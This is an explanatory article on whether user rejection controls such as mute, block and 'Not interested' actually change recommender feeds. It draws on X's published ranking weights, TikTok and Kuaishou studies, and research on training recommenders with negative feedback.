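# How user feedback controls such as hide, mute and unfollow can correct a learned system's outputs

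## What the controls are and what they could correct

A recommender system is a learned system that picks and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. The feeds of TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube each depend on one. The system is learned because engineers fit a statistical model to records of what people did with earlier items, rather than writing out which items suit which person. The model extrapolates from those records, sometimes badly. Companies let users respond with "Not interested", hide, dislike, mute, block and unfollow buttons, and chatbots have a thumbs-down next to the answer. These are all rejection controls, meaning any part of an interface that lets a user refuse an output or ask for less of it.

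Amy Russell, a 35-year-old TikTok user, spent two years watching videos about living with ADHD. They prompted her to see a doctor, and the diagnosis and treatment changed her life for the better. When she no longer wanted the videos, they kept appearing. Scrolling past them without engaging did little to remove them, she recounted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), a reprinted Washington Post investigation. In the viewing history she gave the Post, about one video in eleven dealt with mental health, and on many days she watched for more than an hour.

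The Post had such histories from nearly 900 American users, covering 14.8 million videos. For each video, it counted how many of the previous 50 and the next 50 were on the same topic, and it separated videos that users watched almost to the end from those they skipped. Cancelling the effect of one full viewing took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health. TikTok's spokesperson called the method incomplete. The method is observational. Someone who finishes a video on ADHD may also like it or search for more, and a before-and-after count attributes the effects of those actions to the viewing.

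Russell relied on skipping, but other users pressed the "not interested" button. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who found that TikTok was worsening her obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that the button no longer seemed to work. Lopez, a pregnant woman interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *For pregnant women, the internet can be a nightmare* (2022), used it on alarming pregnancy videos, and by her third trimester she estimated that they made up more than half of her feed. We can't tell from either account whether the button failed, because nobody knows what the feeds would have shown if the women hadn't pressed it.

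### From the pool to the screen

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes how a video reaches a user's screen, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The details differ between platforms, but the main steps are the same. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, approximate method then picks about 500 candidates that the user might want from the remaining items, which can number in the millions. A more exact model predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each candidate. A formula combines these predictions into a ranking score, using a weight that the company sets for each kind of reaction. The platform sorts the candidates by score, reorders them so that one account or subject does not fill the screen, and shows the top few.

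The code that X (2026) published in May for its "For You" feed follows the same route. Candidate posts come from the accounts a user follows and from a search across the whole network. A hard filter then removes posts by accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts that contain muted words, whatever their ranking scores would have been. For the remaining posts, a model adapted from the language model Grok-1 estimates the chances of fifteen reactions. Four of these are rejections: pressing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. These predicted rejections push a post down the ranking. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-made measure of relevance, so the model infers what is relevant to a user from their history of likes, replies and shares.

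The system maximises an objective chosen by the company, some mixture of predicted likes, replies, viewing time and similar measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the items it selects as those "most advantageous to a platform's goals". These goals can coincide with the user's, though nothing in the design guarantees that they will. For instance, platforms add variety to a feed partly because monotony reduces engagement in the long run.

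### Why watching outweighs pressing

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by pressing "Not interested", while the system infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it. TikTok relies so heavily on implicit feedback that in its documentation it tells people who want to shape their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app" (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026).

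Much of this is because people rarely use the controls. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of records from spring 2022 on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. About 29% of users rejected at least one video by pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report". Among those users, 60% rejected no more than one video in a thousand, and over 95% rejected no more than one in a hundred. They watched 7,417 videos each on average. A user who watched that many and rejected one in a thousand would leave about seven button presses and 7,417 watch times. The model in *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) learns from skips and hurried scrolling, because a user's history can contain hundreds of these but few deliberate dislikes.

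Viewing behaviour is a poor guide to which videos people reject. De Toni and colleagues found that watch times on Kuaishou followed the same pattern for rejected videos as for the rest. In both groups, people skipped a large cluster at once and watched a smaller one to the end. So people sit through some videos and then ask not to see them again, and a model that used watch time alone would count those viewings as successes. A skip is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the user disliked the video, was in a hurry or had seen it before.

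Some users realize that the system learns from their behavior and act accordingly. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people who use platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that people skipped posts quickly to send the system a message, and called this intentional implicit feedback. Russell's scrolling was an example. Its weakness is that a skip meant as an instruction leaves the same record as a skip made out of boredom, and the user cannot mark the difference.

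### What each control promises

Unfollow, mute and block act on a source. Mute and block are the strongest of the three. On X, they remove the account's posts before any scoring. Unfollowing is weaker than it once was. It removes an account from one pool of candidate posts, but X lists no filter for unfollowed accounts, so their posts can come back through the search across the network. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also acknowledged, in remarks that Social Media Today reported in 2026, that choosing whom to follow had been a meaningful tool and "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed. YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" also acts on a source, although it appears in a menu beside a single video.

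The wording is vaguer for hide, "Not interested" and dislike, which act on one item. According to YouTube's help page *Manage your recommendations & search results*, "Not interested" feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations". YouTube does not specify how much the feedback changes recommendations, how long the change lasts, or whether it extends from the video to its subject. On a phone or computer, the user can add a reason, but the only choices are "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video".

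Other controls change the stored profile, the record from which the system estimates what a user wants. YouTube lets users delete single videos from their watch history, erase the whole history, or pause recording. It suggests pausing for someone researching a school project on a subject that does not otherwise interest them. According to YouTube's help page, a user who both erases the history and turns it off can remove all video recommendations from the home page. YouTube also stores past rejections in the record, and users can delete these so that they no longer count. TikTok lets users reset their feed.

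Finally, a user can state a rule by muting words, editing a list of topics or writing a request. A muted word on X works as a hard filter. TikTok has a keyword filter and a "Manage Topics" menu that lets users see more or less of 12 subjects. Mental health is not among them, so the menu could not have helped Russell. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them change the list. The advantage of a rule over a button on a post is that it can stop an unwelcome video before the user sees it. But the user must describe what is unwelcome in terms the system can match, which people find hard. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this difficulty an "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026).

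### Item, profile, objective

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) describes YouTube's buttons as a purported way for users to correct the recommender's "mistakes". The word covers faults at three levels, and fixing one can leave the other two unchanged.

At the item level, the fault is an unwanted item on the screen, and a user who hides a video corrects it by removing that video. Muting an account or a word also works at this level but removes many items at once, and the system's estimate of the user's interests may not change.

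The profile level is the system's estimate of what a particular user wants. If a rejection lowers the estimated chance that Russell wants videos on ADHD, she also stops getting ADHD videos from people she has never heard of. This is presumably what most people want when they press "Not interested". *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of code that Twitter had released, argued that a user who spends a little time on negative feedback can train the system to leave things out, though more explicit controls would be far better. But the system has to infer why the user pressed the button. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built an experimental set of feed controls for the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions. When one participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they could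 not read, the system recorded a dislike of art and design.

The objective level concerns what the formula counts as a good result, for this user and for everyone. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users who filled in a survey about their values. The researchers scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds against the answers, and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, blames the use of engagement as a stand-in for interest, since people also reply to what makes them angry. If he is right, the system may correctly predict that a user will reply to a post that angers her, but wrongly treat her reply as a sign that she wants more. Predicting her replies more accurately would then make her feed worse. She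 can reject one such post after another, and X's formula will lower the scores of posts she seems likely to reject, but this does not change the weight the formula gives to replies.

The boundary between profile and objective is not perfectly sharp. Thorburn and colleagues note that Facebook has used weights that differ from user to user, and that companies regularly adjust their weights as priorities change. A company could adjust its weights because rejections were increasing, but that would be the company's decision, and it might never tell the users who pressed the button.

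Russell's problem could arise at either of these levels. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, suggested to the Post that mental health videos may persist in feeds because people want them only some of the time, which would make it hard for any system to keep an accurate picture of those users. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota wondered whether people who see many such videos stay longer or spend more, in which case continuing to show them would serve the system's objective. Both explanations are guesses. They would look the same on Russell's screen, and TikTok discloses too little to choose between them.

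### When a rejection amounts to oversight

Oversight is people's ability to notice that a system behaves badly and to change its behaviour in a way that lasts. A rejection control gives a user that ability only if six things go right.

1. The user notices the fault. In the Pilot study six of the ten participants spotted problems by reading the feed. That works for a surplus of ADHD videos, less well for posts that have silently gone missing, and hardly at all for a pattern across users. Russell had her suspicions, but it took hundreds of people's histories to find that mental health was stickier than cats.
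2. The user knows the control. TikTok puts "Not interested" behind the share menu or a long press on the video.
3. The user aims it at the right thing. One Pilot participant excluded a dietary term by keyword and emptied their feed, because the filter also removed useful posts that merely mentioned it.
4. The output changes. About 8% of the Kuaishou users whom De Toni and colleagues studied met a video again after they had rejected it.
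5. The change lasts. Kaplan and colleagues found that it often does not on TikTok once an account stops rejecting a topic and watches it again, which they call relapse.
6. The user can tell that the control worked. In a session of little more than an hour, the Pilot participants' trust depended more on seeing the system follow through than on how much they could express. One of them would have tolerated about two more appearances of a rejected post before giving up. A real change can still fail here, since, as Kaplan and colleagues observe, a shift that researchers can measure may be smaller than the one the user expected.

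A control could meet all six conditions for items and profiles without changing the system's objective. Russell would then be in charge of her own feed, which is valuable, but TikTok would still treat the same viewing in the same way for everyone else. Whether current controls give her even that much is an empirical question. It depends on whether pressing one changes what the feed shows next and whether that change lasts. Testing this from outside the company requires a method that can cope with mostly private code and with a real person's feed changing for many reasons at once. Another open question is whether people learn to use the controls, given how little feedback they get.

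## How a rejection changes the ranking

Platforms rarely publish the formula that ranks their posts, but X released much of its feed code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026. That August it added the numbers the rebuilt system uses, so anyone can work out how far a post falls when the system expects a user to reject it.

On X, blocking or muting an account, or muting a word, removes posts outright. Pressing "Not interested" can only lower the ranking scores of later posts, and does so only if it changes what a model predicts about the user.

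### Removal before scoring

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Ten filters remove some of them before scoring begins, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* (2026), a walk-through of the January code. One filter removes posts containing muted words, and another removes posts from blocked or muted accounts.

None of the ten filters uses "Not interested" presses, but one drops posts that the user has already seen. A rejected post would therefore have stayed out of the feed even if the user had scrolled past it without pressing anything, so its absence doesn't show that the press worked. To find that out, the user would have to watch for similar posts, which is harder.

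### The weighted sum

The remaining posts go to Phoenix, the model that predicts the user's reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The system multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

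Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, which documents the January release, gives each term of the sum, with negative weights for the four rejections. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the values that X added in August. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. The weight is −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded, from Business Insider.

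Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it. The like adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the post's score and the reply adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, so these two terms total 0.15. A 0.1% chance that the user will press "Not interested" subtracts 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.043, leaving 0.107. If that chance is 0.5% instead, it subtracts 0.216 and the total becomes negative, at −0.066. The 0.1% figure is plausible, since most Kuaishou users who rejected any videos rejected no more than one in a thousand, though Kuaishou is a different kind of platform.

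The same arithmetic gives the point at which each predicted rejection would cancel the 0.15 entirely.

| Predicted rejection | Weight, August 2026 | Chance that cancels a score of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | −31.2 | 1 in 208 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 1 in 288 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 1 in 392 |
| Report | −234 | 1 in 1,560 |

A post with a negative total stays in the ranking. The August code compresses all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so these posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves. This is probably because later steps multiply scores by fractions, which would raise a negative score. For example, the system multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. The system selects 50 posts from the few thousand candidates and shows 35, so a post with a negative total would be shown only if there were hardly any others.

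The sum also includes the predicted time the user will spend viewing the post, weighted at 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, eleven predicted seconds add 0.044, enough to offset a 0.1% chance of "Not interested". The 2023 formula seems to have had no such term. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed that release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the omission. He argued that rewarding passive attention amplifies trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

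### Predictions, not presses

X's formula multiplies the predicted probability that a viewer will like a post by one weight, and the predicted probability that the same viewer will report it by another. It doesn't count likes or reports. After the August release, many people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's code now includes a long comment explaining why this is wrong.

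This mistake is common, and the codepointer walk-through makes it too. It describes the predictions correctly, but then explains why controversial posts persist by multiplying 10,000 likes and 100 blocks by invented weights.

The comment also says that the weights allow for how often people take each action. Reports are very rare, so even an alarming post might have a predicted chance of a report well below one in a thousand, which would barely affect the sum without a large weight. The weights therefore don't rank the actions by severity. Each action lowers a post's score by its weight times its predicted probability. Social Media Today found it interesting that a block has a smaller weight than a mute or a "Not interested", but if X's users block more readily than they mute, predicted blocks could still lower scores more in total. Checking this would require typical values of the predictions,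 which come from a trained model that X has not released.

Since the formula has no term for past presses, pressing "Not interested" affects the ranking only by changing what Phoenix predicts afterwards. At the user's next request, the model uses their recent activity and a longer-lasting representation of them. If it connects the rejected post with a new candidate, it predicts a higher chance of rejection or a lower chance of a like, and the candidate's score falls. (The press can also become training data, which changes the model itself.) In the worked example, the chance of rejection has to rise only from 0.1% to 0.35% to bring the score down to zero. A small change in the prediction can therefore have a large effect, but no rule sets how much one press changes the prediction, and for a given post it may not change it at all.

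Outsiders can calculate from the code how much a given prediction lowers a post's score, but only X can calculate how pressing a feedback control changes that prediction. *What's missing*, an inventory of what X held back in August, lists two things needed for that calculation: the live model's trained parameters and the way the system builds a user's action history.

The effect can also be delayed. After scoring a batch of candidates, the system may store up to 750 of them for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are still available, the system reuses their scores instead of running the model again. Someone who presses "Not interested" and immediately refreshes may therefore see a ranking based on scores from before the press.

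The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) points out that the predictions are specific to each user, so one user's rejection does not lower a post's ranking for everyone. Reports by many people could still hurt a post through training or moderation, which this formula does not cover. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026), X withheld the moderation systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking because it fears that spammers would learn to evade them.

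Because the predictions are personal, codepointer notes, the model will predict few blocks from a user who often engages with controversial posts and does not block their authors. X will then show rage bait selectively to users who tolerate it. Some of these users may not know that the block button exists.

### What can outweigh a predicted rejection

In a sum, a high term can offset a low one, which can't happen with a hard filter. If the post with a 0.5% chance of "Not interested", which scored −0.066, were so provoking that the user's chance of replying was 7% instead of 2%, its reply term would rise to 0.35 and its total to 0.184. It would then rank above the milder post, which scored 0.107, even though the user is five times as likely to reject the provoking one.

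Between people who follow each other, likely likes and replies outweigh a possible rejection even more easily. X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it to 20. The same 10% chance of a like and 2% chance of a reply then add 0.45 to the post's score. Cancelling that takes about a 1 in 96 chance of "Not interested", compared with 1 in 288 for other posts.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call this property of sums "engagement fungibility". They are concerned that predicted likes and reposts, which take one click, can make up for a lack of predicted replies and quotes, which take some thought. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulated how 5,000 posts would spread, half linking to sites with a poor record for accuracy and half to mainstream news. They then changed the scoring rule and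 tracked the gap in exposure between the two groups.

Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap. Of 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four reactions, 74% made it worse. The paper also tested the weights that X published in August 2026, which cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. The gap moved by 0.8, which was not statistically significant (standard error 0.71), and the order of the posts was almost identical (correlation 0.995). This may be because replies and quotes still make up most of the score for low-credibility posts. Going by the average predictions that the paper reports for those posts, their share fell only from about 86% to about 75%. A different kind of rule did narrow the gap, by holding back part of a post's score until its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold.

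The test does not cover rejections, though, because the simulated ranker predicts only replies, reposts, likes and quotes. The four negative weights had no predictions to multiply, so they could not affect the result. The ranker also gives each post the same score for every viewer. The finding is good evidence that adjusting the positive weights changes little, but it does not show whether heavier weights on rejection would keep misinformation away from the people who reject it.

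### Weights that keep moving

Twitter's 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* (2025) traces them to a machine learning repository separate from the main code. Narayanan explained that platforms store such numbers separately because they adjust them often, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time he wrote. The −74 applied to a single prediction that covered several kinds of rejection. PostEverywhere, a vendor of posting tools, lists these as asking to see a post less often and blocking or muting its author. The 2026 formula uses separate predictions for "Not interested", block and mute.

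X has also changed the weights since August. A tracker of its releases recorded −47.52 for "Not interested" in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases in the penalty were exactly 10%. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports did not change, but the weight for a like rose to 0.708.

Multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter, and these have moved in different directions. Negative feedback weighed as much as 148 likes in 2023, while "not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August 2026 and 79 in December. Between August and December, "not interested" rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20. Negative feedback weighed as much as 5.5 replies in 2023, and "not interested" weighed as much as 8.6 in August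 2026. The comparison across years is rough because the old term covered more actions, but a predicted rejection now does less to offset predicted likes and more to offset predicted replies.

### The penalty that faded

The old system also had a rule that acted on the press itself. When a user asked to see fewer posts from an author, the 2023 code removed that author's posts for 14 days. A component called FeedbackFatigueScorer then let them back in at a fifth of their normal score and raised the multiplier in a straight line until it reached 1 after another 140 days:

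multiplier = 0.2 + 0.8 × (days since the removal ended ÷ 140)

For two weeks after the click, the author's posts were removed completely. A post that would normally have scored 0.15 then got 0.03 on day 14, 0.09 on day 84 and its full score again on day 154. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* describes the same recovery but leaves out the two weeks of removal and starts the recovery at the click. It also overstates the effect by saying that one click removes an author for five months, because a post with a high enough score could still appear after day 14.

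Rejecting the same author twice did not increase the penalty, because the code kept one multiplier per author and each new entry overwrote the last. The code also kept separate lists for people whose likes, follows or reposts had brought a post into the feed, so a user could ask for fewer posts that a certain friend had liked without penalising the people who wrote them.

The 2026 system appears to have dropped all this. None of the four scoring steps in the January code reads a list of rejected authors, and neither do any of the five adjustments that the August code makes after the weighted sum. One of these adjustments reduces an author's score to 62.5% for a second post and further for each later one, but it applies to everybody who posts often, whether or not they have been rejected. In May, X announced that it had removed its hand-made measures of relevance and "most heuristics", according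 to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* (2026). That wording allows for exceptions, and a similar rule could survive in a part of the system that X has not published, but there is no sign of one.

Under the old rule, a user who pressed the button got a known result for a known period, and anyone with the code could check it. The new system may do better, for instance by learning that the user is tired of a whole subject, or it may do nothing, and the user can't know which to expect.

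### Muting and predicted rejection compared

A mute works by looking up a name on a list. It doesn't depend on guessing why the user is annoyed or on how good the model is, and it lasts until the user lifts it. But it covers only what is on the list. Someone who mutes one account that posts about a football club will still see posts about the club from other accounts. Muting the club's name hides posts that mention it from any account, but misses posts that use a nickname or only a picture.

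A predicted rejection can cover all of these if Phoenix has learned that this user rejects posts about the club. But Phoenix may generalize too broadly or too narrowly from the user's feedback. A user who was only tired of one rude fan could stop seeing football posts they would have enjoyed, and would probably never find out.

When a user mutes an account, the filter removes that account's posts. The mute can also help the model predict which other accounts the user would mute. The weight of −58.8 applies only to those other accounts.

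By the published numbers, unfollowing also has little effect. An original post from the unfollowed account no longer keeps its full score and is instead multiplied by 0.75, like other posts from accounts the user does not follow. A post worth 0.15 drops to 0.11. If the two people followed each other, the post also loses the extra reply weight and drops from 0.45 to 0.11. The system applies 26 further visibility checks to posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the unfollowed account's posts have more chances to be dropped. They may still be shown if the user used to reply to that account.

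## How a model learns from rejections

When someone presses "Not interested" on X, the rejection becomes part of the history that the model uses for later requests. Engineers can also use it as a training example to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a history into predictions. How the model uses a rejection in the history depends on its training, so a model trained only on likes may make little use of rejections.

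A sequential recommender reads the items a user has watched or clicked, in order, and predicts which item the user will respond well to next. Google used one to pick hundreds of candidates from a huge collection before any ranking. Models used for this step mostly learned from positive responses, and rejections were left to later stages. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) changed Google's model to learn from negative feedback too.

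### A second term in the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are poor. Google's model summarises a user's history as a list of numbers, s, and describes each item y by a list of the same length, v_y. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score s · v_y. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores of all the items into probabilities that add up to 1:

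p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) ÷ (sum of exp(s · v_j) over every item j)

If the user liked item y, the loss for that example is −log p(y | s). At a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and at 0.5 it is 0.69, so training pushes up the probabilities of items that people went on to like. For a rejected item, Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss, −log(1 − p(y | s)). This is 0.22 at a probability of 0.2 and only 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so training pushes the probability down. The whole loss is

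L = −Σ r_i log p(y_i | s_i) − Σ w_i log(1 − p(y_i | s_i))

The first sum runs over the training examples with a positive response and the second over those with a rejection. In example i, y_i is the item and s_i is the summary of the user's history at that moment. The weights r_i and w_i set how much each example counts. Engineers can give a deliberate dislike a larger w_i than a skip, for instance. (These weights act during training, whereas X's ranking weights multiply finished predictions.)

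For a rejected item, the term −log(1 − p) has a slope of 1/(1 − p), which is almost exactly 1 when the item's probability p is one in a million. Reusing the term for liked items with its sign reversed would be simpler, but that gives log p, whose slope is 1/p and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For the same item the slope would be a million, which can make training unstable over an item the model would hardly ever recommend anyway.

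### What it changed at Google

Wang and colleagues tested the new loss on real users of a short-form platform that serves billions of people. They also ran a simulation to isolate the effect of one press, because a real person can't both press the button and not press it. Each of 2,000 simulated users consumed 49 recommended items at random and then split into two copies at the 50th. Both copies watched that item for the same long time, but only one then disliked it. The researchers compared how many of each copy's next recommendations came from the same creator as the 50th item or from the same content cluster, a group of similar items.

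| How the model used dislikes | Dislike rate on the homepage | Similar items after a dislike (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | baseline | no change |
| As input only | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% by content, −22.8% by creator |
| Left disliked items out of the input | −0.84% | not reported |
| As input and in training | −2.44% | −60.8% by content, −64.1% by creator |

Using dislikes in training made far more difference than using them only as input. The two columns differ so much in size because the simulation isolates one model at the moment after a dislike, while the live test counts dislikes by everyone, including the majority who rarely press the button, on a platform whose ranking stage already responded to dislikes. The rate at which people disliked the same creator again, which fell by 9.6% in the live test, is closer to the simulated figure.

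The simulated fall of about 60% therefore does not predict what a user would see. It also covers only the recommendations immediately after the button press, so it does not show whether the effect lasts.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used skips, which are much more common than dislikes, as rejections. This time the gain was in overall enjoyment, one measure of which rose by 0.40%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day also rose, by 0.61%. So at least here, learning from rejections also helped the platform keep people around.

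### Contrasting likes with rejections

A model also needs examples of what not to recommend. Engineers often supply these by picking items at random, which makes the task too easy. On the internet radio service Pandora, a random song usually belongs to another genre, and more than 99% of the time models can tell it from a song the user likes. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (Mei, Bembom and Ehmann, 2024) set a harder test, in which the model had to tell a song with a thumbs-up from one with a thumbs-down on the same station. Real thumbs-downs and skips improved accuracy by about 6%. As at Google, nearly all the gain came from using them in training rather than as input.

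More recent methods compare the two kinds of feedback directly. Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, split each user's history into liked and disliked items and train a separate network on each. One learns to predict the next liked item and the other the next disliked item. A third, contrastive term of the loss links them:

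contrastive loss = −log [exp f(h, y) ÷ (exp f(h, y) + sum of exp f(h, j) over the user's disliked items j)]

Here h is the first network's summary of the liked items so far, y is the next liked item, and f measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The loss is small when h is much closer to y than to the items the user disliked. Two further weights set how much the second and third terms count. *Negative Feedback Really Matters* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies contrastive learning to a graph of positive and negative feedback instead of a sequence.

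Ivanova and colleagues tested their model on film ratings, toy reviews and viewing records from a streaming service. They measured how often the next item a user liked appeared among ten recommendations, and how often the next item a user disliked did. The rates below are the difference between the two, for the smaller of their two film datasets and for the toy reviews.

| Model | Liked film | Disliked film | Liked toy | Disliked toy |
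|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, with no distinction | 16.8% | 18.4% | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Trained on liked items only | 15.9% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Ivanova and colleagues | 17.2% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 6.9% |

The model that treated liked and disliked items alike recommended the disliked ones more often. Most of the improvement came from leaving disliked items out of training. Training on them as negative examples brought back some of the liked items but did not further reduce the disliked ones. The test is easier than real use, because between 38% and 50% of its interactions counted as negative. The share was this high because the dividing line was the median rating, so for toys anything below five stars counted as a rejection.

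When this model makes recommendations, it uses only the list of items the user has liked. A new dislike has no effect on the next batch except that the disliked item isn't added to that list. It can affect later batches only after engineers retrain the model.

### Too few presses to learn from

A model on a real platform receives few deliberate rejections. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) puts explicit negative feedback at about 0.3% of all interactions.

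Dislikes are so rare that predicting them is very hard, even with the data of a billion-user service. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model for YouTube Shorts and scores it on how well it picks out the videos that get a given reaction, where 1 is a perfect score. The model scored 0.319 for likes and 0.0054 for dislikes. The system it replaced scored 0.0038 for dislikes. Rarity itself lowers this kind of score, so the scores for likes and dislikes aren't strictly comparable. Still, nearly all the videos that such a model flags as likely to get a dislike will not get one.

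Adding other kinds of data can make a model worse at predicting rejections. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CONREC*, trained a language model to predict which products a user of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, would reject. With an existing method, adding the user's clicks and purchases to the list of past rejections cut the hit rate by 45%. The record of clicks and purchases was typically at least five times as long as the list of rejections, and it drew the model's attention away from the rejections. The researchers avoided this by training in stages, first on the last three days of rejections, then on all of them, and only then on the clicks and purchases too.

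Another way to get more examples is to count videos that users were shown but didn't click as rejections. *DualGR* (Yi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this for a Kuaishou feed that shows several videos on the screen at once, applying the same −log(1 − p) loss to the unclicked videos. A person may not click a video because another one caught their eye, or because they never looked at it. The researchers gave the penalty a tenth of the weight of a click, and found that too large a penalty suppressed videos people liked. They measured the online hit rate, which is how often a set of candidates contains a video that the user goes on to choose. For sets of 1,000 candidates it was 19.5% with the penalty and 17.6% without it, so even these doubtful rejections carry some information.

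De Toni and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They choose a limit, for example that on average at most 1% of recommended videos may be ones the user would reject, and then look for a cutoff on the model's scores that respects it. Recorded rejections from n users supply the test. The cutoff must satisfy

n/(n + 1) × (average share rejected) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the average share of unwanted videos in the records must be no more than about 0.9%. This margin compensates for the limited number of records and shrinks as more are added. When the cutoff leaves too few videos, the method fills the gaps with ones the user has already watched and not rejected. The guarantee holds only on average, so one person could still get a feed full of unwanted videos. It also holds only if future users behave like those in the records.

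### What a press means

Facebook found in 2015 that people don't always hide a post because they dislike it. Its engineers Tas and Wang (2015) reported in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* that a small group of people hid almost every post in their News Feed, including posts they had just liked or commented on. Slate's Will Oremus, quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email*, wrote that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. Some of these "superhiders" were marking posts as read, the way people archive messages in Gmail.

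A model that gave every hide the same weight would have learned mostly from that 5%. Facebook made hides count less for the habitual hiders only, and they began to see more posts from friends and pages they followed. Tas and Wang warned page owners that the total number of hides would probably go up, since these people would now have more posts to hide. Hides are thus an unreliable measure of how unhappy people are, because in this case a better feed was expected to produce more of them.

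Facebook could spot these users because their likes contradicted their hides, but most button presses come with no such clue. Someone may reject a song because they dislike it, or because the station has played it too often. Mei and colleagues point out that people give the same song a thumbs-up on one station and a thumbs-down on another. A listener who enjoys both jazz and rock may not want them in the same session. If the training data leaves out the station, the two ratings seem to contradict each other.

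Not using a control is ambiguous too. De Toni and colleagues found that nearly 9% of the Kuaishou users they studied rejected a video when they saw it again, after not rejecting it the first time. On average, they watched it for half a second the first time and for almost eleven seconds before rejecting it. They may not have seen enough of it the first time, or may not have thought it worth opening the menu to reject it.

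Chang and colleagues account for some of this doubt in their YouTube Shorts model. One part of the model predicts each reaction from the length of the video, the session and the user's general habits, without any information about whether the video suits the user. A second part learns only from what the first part doesn't predict. If somebody dislikes nearly everything, the first part should already predict the next dislike, so that dislike has little effect on the second part. This method applies to every user the kind of correction that Facebook made for one group.

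The second part also separately estimates how much the user will watch, how likely they are to react at all, and whether the reaction will be favourable. Liked and disliked videos scored about the same on the first estimate but differed by 1.7 to 2 standard deviations on the third. In a 14-day live test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of enjoyment by 2.67%, though this reflects the whole redesign, not just the handling of dislikes.

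### People can only reject what they see

Even a sincere rejection may be weak evidence of what the user dislikes most. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba ranked product categories by how often each Taobao user rejected them. The next product a user rejected came from that user's most-rejected category only 7% of the time, and from one of the top four 17% of the time.

Taobao's own filtering is the likely reason. If a user repeatedly rejects bulky shoes, Taobao stops showing them, so the next thing the user rejects has to be something else, such as wired headphones. A model that learns to predict the next rejection will then learn about headphones and about what Taobao chooses to show, while the user's strongest dislike disappears from the data because Taobao has filtered out the shoes.

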